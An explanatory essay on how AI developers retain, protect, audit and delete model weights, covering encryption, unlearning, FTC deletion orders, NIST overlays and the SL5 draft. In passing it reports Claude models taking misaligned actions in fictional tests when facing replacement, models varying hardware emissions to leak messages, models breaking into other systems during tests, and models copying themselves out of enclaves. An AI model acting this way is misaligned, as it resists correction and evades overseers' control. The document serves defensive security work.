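Deleting a file normally removes only the entry that records where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Secure erasure makes them unrecoverable, and the standard US guide to it is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), also known as SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) describe three methods in the July draft of the current version:

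- **Clear** overwrites the storage through its ordinary interface, which defeats simple recovery tools.
- **Purge** defeats even a state-of-the-art laboratory and may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** does the same but ruins the device, for example by melting or burning it.

Overwriting can miss data because some drives have more storage space than users can access. In one of the draft's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical space and makes only 900 available to the user, but it may have stored user data anywhere in the full 1,024.

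Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its information is, and warn that it will probably lose control of some of it otherwise. Deletion therefore works only if the organisation controls every copy. Hospitals, for example, don't fully meet this condition because they send records to insurers and other clinics.

A developer can be sure it has deleted every copy of an old checkpoint only if somebody has kept track of them. Researchers copy checkpoints into project folders, compress them and fine-tune them. A search by hash finds exact duplicates but misses the compressed and fine-tuned versions. RAND's list of controls includes a central inventory of models in production, which would leave out most intermediate checkpoints. A developer should therefore extend the inventory to every saved checkpoint file.

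Backups are meant to survive the loss of the original, so they also survive its deliberate deletion. Removing one file from a backup set can require rewriting the whole set, and many organisations wait for the set to expire instead. If backups last 90 days, a checkpoint that an engineer deletes on 1 March can survive until 30 May. The developer also needs a list of what it has deleted, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring those files back.

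A cloud provider may keep several physical copies of what its customer sees as one file, and the customer can't inspect or shred the disks. If a thief has a copy they can already read, the developer can't erase it, and deleting the original only deprives the developer of its own copy.

### Destroying the key

Chandramouli and Hibbard say that for cloud storage the only viable way to purge data may be cryptographic erase, which destroys an encryption key instead of the data. Before writing weights *W* to disk, the system encrypts them with a secret key *k* and stores only the result:

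*C* = *E*(*k*, *W*).

Anyone who has the key *k* can recover the weights *W* from the ciphertext *C*. Once every copy of *k* is gone, *C* is useless to anyone who can't break the encryption. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so the developer has to erase 32 bytes, which typically takes a fraction of a second, instead of 2 terabytes.

Destroying the key also works on copies that the developer has lost track of. A forgotten backup or stolen disk that contains only *C* becomes unreadable. Overwriting doesn't work on lost copies, because somebody has to find a disk before overwriting it.

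Destroying the encryption key does not reliably erase the weights if someone stored them unencrypted on the device before turning encryption on, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup or with a third party. Servers that are running the model hold decrypted weights in memory, so the developer has to shut them down too. A thief who has already copied the key, or the decrypted weights from memory, keeps access to the model.

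If a developer encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, it can delete one checkpoint by destroying its key and keep the others. For a model meant to last for decades, the risk is that an accident destroys the key and makes the model unrecoverable. One solution is to split the key into five shares, each held by a different custodian, and allow any three to rebuild it. The key can then still be rebuilt if two custodians lose their shares, but the developer must destroy at least three shares to delete the model.

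### An inventory for one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights for 100,000 steps and saves its state every 1,000. To allow training to resume, each save must include more than the weights used to run the model. A common training method stores a high-precision copy of each weight and two running averages based on its recent gradients, at four bytes each. A full save is then 12 terabytes, and the run's 100 saves total 1,200 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them all would cost $24,000 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of training. The developer therefore needs a deletion schedule, because storage costs are too low to be a reason to delete old checkpoints.

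The illustrative schedule below keeps 12 of the 100 saves, along with versions made from the last one.

| Saved file | Purpose | Confidentiality label | When to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest three saves during training, in full | Recovery after a crash | High until tested | When newer saves replace them, unless listed below |
| Steps 35,000 and 75,000, in full, each just before a change of training data | Going back if the new data prove bad | High until tested | When no model trained on the later data is in use |
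| Every 10,000th step up to 90,000, weights only | Research on how abilities develop | High until tested, then according to the results | Review after two years |
| Step 100,000, weights only | Starting point for fine-tuning | High | When nothing built from it is in use |
| Version without safeguards | Tests of dangerous capabilities | High, in its own category | When evaluators no longer need it |
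| Released version | Service, then preservation | High | Never, if the developer has promised to preserve it |
| Compressed copies on servers | Answering customers | High | When the version retires |
| The other 88 saves | None | High until tested | Within 30 days of the end of the run |

The 12 retained saves occupy 44 terabytes, because ten of them contain only the weights, stored at two bytes per weight. They also let an auditor check part of the training by starting from the full save at step 35,000, repeating the next 5,000 steps and comparing the result with the weights at step 40,000. This takes about 5 percent of the compute used in the original run. A shorter check would need saves that are closer together, so the auditor would have to ask for them before the developer deletes the other 88.

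### Reasons to keep old weights

RAND's list of controls includes regular backups of weights in secure locations, since a developer that loses its only copy has to pay for the training again. Old checkpoints are also useful to researchers. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia series so that others could study how language models change during training.

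In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users who value particular models and research that compares old models with new ones. It also said that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and that models might be less likely to do this if they found retirement less concerning. Most speculatively, it said that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

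Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, and it doesn't promise to keep all of them available. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A model that the company only preserves can be stored encrypted and offline, because no inference server needs to read it.

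Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights until it is safe to release them. This would strengthen the promise, but the new custodian would need security as good as Anthropic's.

The cost of guarding old weights depends more on the number of places than on the number of files. If each site has an independent chance *p* of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft from *n* sites in *t* years is

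1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

If *p* is assumed to be 1 percent, the risk over ten years is about 10 percent for one site and 26 percent for three. Adding another checkpoint to an existing vault barely changes these figures, although a successful thief could take more. A developer can therefore keep a preservation promise at modest risk by storing released models at two offline sites, so that a copy survives a fire at one of them, and by deleting old weights from research servers.

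### Deleting a record after training

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their data. A developer can delete a record from its training data in seconds, which keeps the record out of future training runs. But deleting the record doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. Wilf-Townsend calls what remains an "algorithmic shadow", a term from the legal scholar Tiffany Li. The model may repeat the record, or use patterns learned from it to infer private facts about people who were never in the data.

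The direct remedy is to retrain without the record, computing *T*(*W*₀, *D* ∖ {*x*}, *h*), and then to repeat any later fine-tuning. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on *x* reduces the computation needed. If the run goes through its data once in random order, the earliest of *m* records to be removed appears on average after a fraction 1/(*m* + 1) of the run, and restarting from that point saves the same fraction of the work. The average saving is half for one record, 9 percent for 10 records and 1 percent for 100.

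In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed limiting retraining by dividing the data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one small model. The method doesn't suit a frontier model, which gets its abilities from training one very large network on all the data.

A more practical option is to train the base model without data that someone may later withdraw. A hospital that trains only an adapter on its patients' notes can delete and retrain the adapter without changing the base model.

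### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of some data from an existing model without retraining it from scratch. One simple method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting them. The model usually gets worse at other things too.

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) compares unlearning methods on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, using a dataset of facts about invented authors. The original model scored 0.070 on the paper's measure of extraction success. The table gives some of the results after unlearning.

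| Method | Usefulness of the new model | Extraction from the new model alone | Extraction using both old and new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | 0.567 | 0.005 | 0.120 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.240 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the remaining data | 0.516 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

Retraining almost eliminated extraction when the attacker had only the new model. But an attacker who had both models did better than one who had only the original, because the differences between them gave clues to what the developer had removed. The effect may differ in size in larger models trained on real records. Still, the result gives a developer a strong reason to delete the old checkpoint after retraining, or at least to guard it closely, though neither is possible if the developer has already published the old weights.

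Other methods leave the weights unchanged and use instructions or filters to stop the model from revealing the information. These can help when people use the model through an interface, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

Unlearning can also look more successful than it is. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model that seems to have forgotten information in a standard test may still reveal it when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. Further training can also bring back information that seemed lost, a problem that *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tries to address. As of late 2026, unlearning can make a model less likely to disclose information to ordinary users, but a developer shouldn't certify it as erasure.

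### Orders to delete models

Regulators can order a developer to delete a model, which avoids the problem of removing data from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019. It ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements, to destroy the data and any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from them. The FTC later accused Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, of keeping pictures after promising to delete them when users deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those pictures and the models it had developed using its users' uploads.

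Wilf-Townsend lists similar orders up to January 2025 and gives two main arguments for them. A company that deletes only the data might keep some or even most of what it gained by breaking the law, and the model can go on causing harm. He objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful document among 260 million could force the deletion of a frontier model, even if the document contributed nothing to the model's value and the developer didn't know it was there. He proposes that courts consider the developer's culpability, the hardship to each side and whether a narrower remedy would work.

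That test is fairer for a frontier model but harder to apply, because nobody can reliably measure how much one document contributed. The orders so far have mostly involved narrower systems, such as face recognition, where the link between the data and the product was much clearer. Wilf-Townsend also points out that no court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote.

The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. On 30 March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement barred misleading statements about privacy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Clarifai, which the FTC didn't accuse of wrongdoing, told a member of Congress in April that it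 had deleted the models trained on the photos anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted 3 million photos but didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

To obey an order like the one Everalbum received, a developer has to know which checkpoints were trained on the data and which later models came from those checkpoints. It could find both in the records it keeps for tracing poisoned documents. Without those records, it might have to delete far more than the order required, or certify a deletion that it couldn't confirm.

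### How long to keep access logs

The OkCupid case also shows that a data transfer can take years to come to light. The FTC opened its investigation after a newspaper article in 2019, five years after the photos were transferred. A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, told federal agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper storage. On that schedule, a log of the transfer would have been deleted by mid-2017.

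NIST's control on log retention (AU-11) lets each organisation decide how long to keep its logs. A developer should keep the access log for a model's weights for as long as any copy exists and for some years after deleting the last one. A long period is useful because US law lets a company bring a federal civil claim for trade secret theft up to three years after it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. A theft discovered after a decade may therefore still reach a court if the evidence has survived.

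Privacy is a better reason than storage space to delete log entries. A thousand entries a day at 500 bytes each take up only about 180 megabytes a year, but they are also personal data about employees, and the GDPR's limit on how long such data may be kept covers staff in Europe as well as customers. A developer can limit the long-term log to raw reads, exports, key releases and permission changes. It can also replace names with numbers and store the list that links them separately. Badge records and general computer monitoring records can be deleted much sooner, except for entries that relate to an export.

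Old logs also have to stay readable. NIST lists long-term retrieval as an enhancement to AU-11, and a developer that changes its logging software should check that it can still open and verify the old files. When a developer deletes a checkpoint, it should keep the file's hash and a record of who destroyed it, when and how. If an exact copy appears online ten years later, the developer can identify the checkpoint from the hash and use the log to find out who had access to it.

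## What written standards keep, alter and add for model weights

NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep its access logs, and many of its other controls leave similar choices open. Several groups have started to make those choices for AI systems. Their work is good evidence of how well rules written for records apply to model weights, because they had to decide whether each control would protect weights as written, needed new details or had to be replaced.

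### Catalogue, baseline and overlay

SP 800-53 lists hundreds of controls but does not specify which ones an organisation should use. NIST publishes selections from the catalogue, called baselines, in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. It has one baseline each for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems, and another for privacy. A federal agency takes the highest of its system's scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability and starts from the matching baseline. A system that scores high only for confidentiality therefore starts from the full high-impact baseline. NIST uses the highest score because a failure in one of these objectives usually ends up damaging the others.

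The agency then tailors the baseline. It can remove controls that don't apply, substitute others, set the values that controls leave open and add more controls from the catalogue, but it has to record its reasons for each removal. An overlay lets much of this tailoring be done once for a whole class of systems. The abstract of SP 800-53B describes overlays as a way to customise baselines for particular communities, technologies and environments.

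For example, the catalogue's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve certain actions and leaves a blank for those actions. A baseline either includes or omits the control, while an overlay for weights can fill in the blank with "copying a checkpoint".

### What the ordinary baselines leave out

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging (AU-2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
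| Least privilege (AC-6) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approved software only (CM-7(5)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logs on a physically separate system (AU-9(2)) | No | No | Yes |
| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | No | No | Yes |
| Role-based access control (AC-3(7)) | No | No | No |
| Write-once storage for logs (AU-9(1)) | No | No | No |
| Signed components (CM-14) | No | No | No |
| Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | No | No | No |

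None of NIST's baselines includes dual authorisation. They also omit the catalogue's four separate versions of it, which cover changing a system, handling audit records, deleting backups and wiping storage media. An agency could therefore meet the high baseline and still let one administrator copy everything on the system.

NIST says its baselines don't address some conditions, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who get into a network and stay there), and that organisations facing these probably need more controls. All the baselines do include training staff to recognise insider threats. But a frontier developer has to expect both disloyal staff and foreign intelligence services, so by NIST's account it probably needs more controls than even the high baseline provides.

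NIST's baselines also assume general-purpose computers that are connected to a network and shared by many users. This describes a hospital's records system well, but not an isolated enclave that runs a handful of approved programs, and NIST accepts that some baseline controls may not apply to such an enclave.

The high baseline includes sending backups to a second storage site (CP-9(5)). This could do harm for an enclave that holds only old research checkpoints, because it would create another place to steal them from in order to protect files that the developer could do without. NIST classes the control as supporting only availability, so an organisation may downgrade it if the system's availability score is low, a risk assessment supports the change and the information remains as well protected as before. A developer that applied the high baseline without tailoring it would still send the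 backups to a second site.

### The SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay on SP 800-53 for defending against the most capable attackers on RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that those thanked don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

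The draft adapts 42 controls from SP 800-53 and one from another NIST publication. The table sorts them by how much Thiergart and colleagues changed them. "Kept" covers controls where they only filled in blanks, applied the existing wording to a particular place or device, or pointed to existing guidance. "Strengthened" covers controls that now require something the original wording doesn't. A few controls could go in either column.

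| Family | Kept with new parameters | Substantially strengthened | From outside the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2: dual authorisation, human review of flagged data | 2: isolation and screening of outside data | – |
| Configuration management | – | 1: approved software only | – |
| Identification and authentication | – | 1: accelerators prove their identity and software | – |
| Physical protection | 3: escorts, double-door entrances, limits on emissions | – | Facility rules |
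| Programme management | 1: insider threat programme | – | – |
| Personnel security | 3: job grading, screening, access agreements | – | – |
| Acquisition | 4, including screening of suppliers' staff | 1: security features written into chip contracts | – |
| Supply chain | 6, including checks for counterfeit parts | 2: tamper protection in use and during manufacture | 1: inventory of suppliers |
| Communications protection | 5, including hardware storage for keys | 6, including the outbound limit | – |
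| System integrity | 3, including checks when a chip starts up | 2: poisoned data treated as malicious code, signatures on all accelerator code | – |
| Total | 27 | 15 | 1, plus the facility rules |

The controls on people change least, because a company has to grade jobs, screen staff and watch for warning signs whether it holds tax returns or model weights. Thiergart and colleagues mostly specify intervals and levels for these controls. More than half of the strengthened controls concern communications and system integrity. Ordinary controls generally treat the computer that opens a protected file as trusted, but the SL5 draft treats the computer that hosts an accelerator as untrusted.

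The identification control shows how much this can change a familiar rule. NIST's wording requires a system to identify a device before connecting to it, which an office network might do by checking the device's network address. Thiergart and colleagues ask for remote attestation:

1. As the accelerator starts up, it measures the software it is loading.
2. It signs those measurements with a key protected by its own hardware.
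3. The machine that holds the data checks the signature and the measurements.
4. Only then does it send the data.

An attacker who had replaced the accelerator's built-in software would fail the third step. The developer also has to test a sample of new accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they block the host computer and reject unsigned code.

Nine of the draft's controls come from the NIST catalogue's families for access control, configuration management, identification and physical protection. NIST had written all nine by 2020, before RAND defined SL5. Only three are in NIST's high baseline, and the other six are in no baseline. For these families, protecting weights partly means using existing strong controls that most agencies never need.

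#### Rules for buildings

SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for the draft's construction rules. Thiergart and colleagues take these rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Every machine with a network path to protected models must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling leave no gaps. The zone must be soundproofed and can't have windows unless safety codes require them. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, and the rules also forbid cameras and microphones for video calls.

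Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the zone also needs shielding. Racks that process protected models inside a weight enclave need a second layer that weakens signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. According to Thiergart and colleagues, shielding also guards against a risk that the original rules didn't have to address, because an advanced model might vary the hardware's emissions to send messages out.

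The intelligence directive also requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if material is in the open and within fifteen if it is locked in an approved container. A data centre cannot lock a running server in a document safe, so it would presumably have to meet the five-minute limit.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter about conduits than the intelligence rules, which require hardened, alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted data. The draft requires them for all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. On links between sites, it also calls for two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

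Thiergart and colleagues say that the building rules a developer needs depend on whether it is worried only about stolen weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and models acting on their own. Soundproofing, for example, protects conversations about new training methods but does little to protect weights.

#### What the draft leaves open

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting systems. It has no controls from NIST's audit family, but their absence is not evidence about whether logs are useful for weights. A few logging duties already appear under other headings; for instance, the developer has to keep a tamper-evident log of its checks on accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build later versions on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data, and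 say that most controls from existing high-security baselines will still be necessary.

A more important omission is that the outbound limit has no number. Thiergart and colleagues tell each organisation to set a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and list specific thresholds among their open questions. Two companies could therefore claim to follow the same control even if one company's limit might delay a thief by ten years and the other's, set a hundred times higher, by only five weeks. Until a later version sets a minimum, an auditor has to ask whether a company has a limit, what speed it chose and why.

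It is also uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether the proposed checks on their code will work for training and interpretability research. Thiergart and colleagues include no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, although they expect defences against foreign states to address many of the same risks.

### Other lists of controls

There is less official guidance for developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is the project page for a planned series of overlays. NIST renamed the series in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The plan covers five uses: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI systems. NIST names model weights among the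 components the overlays will address.

When NIST updated the page that month, the newest document on it was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which includes systems for tasks such as scoring loan applications. The page had no draft of the overlay for AI developers, the one most relevant to frontier weights. So more than a year after NIST published its concept paper in August 2025, there was still no official US overlay that a frontier developer could apply.

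RAND lists 19 controls for model weights in a table separate from its security levels. They include encryption, role-based access, network segmentation, secure backups and badge systems. For each control, RAND names the threats it reduces, using lists from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which catalogue software and machine-learning risks. RAND matches 16 of the 19 controls to "model theft".

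That label is too broad to show how strong a control has to be. A foreign intelligence service and an amateur with a stolen password can both commit model theft, but a badge system that keeps out the amateur may hardly inconvenience the intelligence service. The table also has no outbound limit and no rule that two people must approve a copy. It lists backups as a way to help prevent unauthorised access, theft and replication, but backups do nothing to stop theft. The table is most useful as a checklist for a company that has yet to cover the basics.

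MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, took a similar approach in SAFE-AI, a 2025 framework for securing systems that contain AI. It links SP 800-53 controls to threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, and considers four parts of a system: its environment, platform, model and data. This helps assessors who know SP 800-53 see which controls apply to an unfamiliar attack. SAFE-AI was written for organisations that run any kind of AI-enabled system, so weights are only one of the many assets it covers.

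| Document | Status | Attackers in view | Assets in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Frontier models, research, inputs and outputs |
| NIST's AI overlays | Outline for one of five uses | Not yet specified in a full draft | AI systems of many kinds, with weights as one component |
| RAND's table | Published | Types of attack, without levels of skill | Model weights |
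| SAFE-AI | Published | Techniques listed in ATLAS | Environment, platform, model and data |

Of these, only the SL5 draft states how much money, time and skill the attacker has. If a control is matched only to a type of attack, a developer can't use it to judge when to stop adding protection.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

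Under the code, a company first sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The company then adopts measures that meet the goal. The code's list for unreleased weights has much in common with RAND's: a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption in storage and in transit, security reviews of the software that can reach them, and direct access for only a few people. A company can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same objective.

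Under the code, a company must also protect a model's weights until it has published or securely deleted them, but it doesn't have to protect a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible for old models, though that depends on how the company compares them, since a model that is weaker overall might still be better at one dangerous task.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, but a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million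 per violation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights or theft of them counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found its best model on a foreign server might have no duty under this provision to tell anyone until someone was hurt, when it would be too late to warn likely victims. HIPAA sets a stricter rule for hospitals, which must notify patients of most breaches of unsecured records within 60 days of discovery, whether or not anyone has misused the data.

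### What developers promise and what they have reached

Developers' safety frameworks describe attackers more specifically than either law does. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or certain weapons, and roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The company argues that these protections achieve much less if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

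When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound bandwidth and approval by two people for access to weights. Anthropic's security standard covered most attackers without state backing, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with significant access, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3 on insiders. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 calls for third-party auditors to check the company's security regularly.

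A framework states what a company intends to do, but much less is public about what companies have achieved. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, which is consistent with the estimate of roughly SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds that, on the default path, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, which is when it thinks they would need it most.

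Both are judgements by people who follow the field, and the SL5 Task Force exists to promote better security. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment that places it at a RAND level. Developers have a fair reason to be discreet, because a list of missing controls would help an attacker. But they could publish an overall level, or the class of attacker an assessor thought they could stop, without revealing their specific gaps.

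### Certificates and attackers

Companies usually cite ISO 27001 or SOC 2 to show customers that they take security seriously. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls to address them and keep both under review. An outside auditor certifies that it does so. The company decides which parts of the business the certificate covers, so the certificate could cover the service that customers use but not the cluster where the company trains new models.

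A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked as described over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor assesses the controls against general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy.

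These audits catch lapses that thieves often depend on, such as a former employee's account that still works or an approval rule that everyone skips, but they can miss a single theft. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every export from its enclave, and staff carry out 1,000 exports in a year, one of which is a theft under a forged approval. An auditor who examines 25 exports has a 2.5 percent chance of picking the theft, and even then the forged approval may look valid. The auditor could therefore truthfully report that the control operated all year, despite the theft.

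Judging controls one at a time can also mislead. NIST observes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed each control separately, although one failure may not affect the protection that a group of controls provides together. Conversely, every control may pass while an attacker gets in by a route that none of them covers. If a developer had a 98 percent chance of having closed each of RAND's 38 routes to theft, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 46 percent chance of having closed them all.

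Showing that an attacker would fail requires a simulated attack. NIST's high baseline includes penetration tests, in which an independent team looks for ways into a system. Red-team exercises, which imitate a determined adversary more fully, are in no baseline. The catalogue's control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to test whether data can get out. A developer could put a harmless file the size of a checkpoint in its enclave, give the testers an ordinary engineer's account and measure how much of the file they could remove before anyone stopped them.

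Failed attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. If an attacker has a probability *q* of succeeding each time, the chance of *n* failures in a row is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* were 45 percent, five attempts in a row would still all fail about one time in 20. A developer would need 59 independent failures to rule out a 5 percent success rate with the same confidence. These results would apply only to attackers no better than the testers. No company can hire a red team with 1,000 people, a billion dollars and years to spend, so nobody can test SL5 directly.

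A few protections don't depend on the attacker's skill, and an auditor can check them by measurement and inspection. For a slow cable out of an enclave, the auditor can measure its speed, inspect the building for other connections and calculate the shortest time in which a checkpoint could be sent out. A slow cable doesn't stop a thief from carrying out a drive, so the building rules are necessary too.

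The checker must also be independent. For intelligence facilities, a government official decides whether a building meets the rules. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign that decision to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, but they leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An officer who refused to certify a new data centre could delay the employer's most important project by months.

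### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they operate as intended, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

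The companies agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that they would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and will aim for a first review by the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

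On this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before the company has the standards to audit against. The company also writes those standards, so if it set a very loose outbound limit, an auditor could confirm that the limit worked even though it would barely slow a thief.

It isn't clear whether the auditors will check how weights are protected. The controls that Mascellino describes monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and are meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems. This emphasis is understandable after a year in which several companies' models did that during tests. But such controls may not stop a thief from taking the weights, and Mascellino mentions no duty to prevent theft.

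A limit on what can leave an enclave restrains both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself, so an auditor who examines the network for one risk will learn something about the other. A company that wanted more direct evidence about the security of its weights could write the auditor's contract to name a RAND attacker class, provide access to the enclave and its staff, and ask whether that attacker would fail. The board would need to know the answer, because a company's approval rules could operate as described even if ten skilled professionals with a million dollars would probably get the weights.
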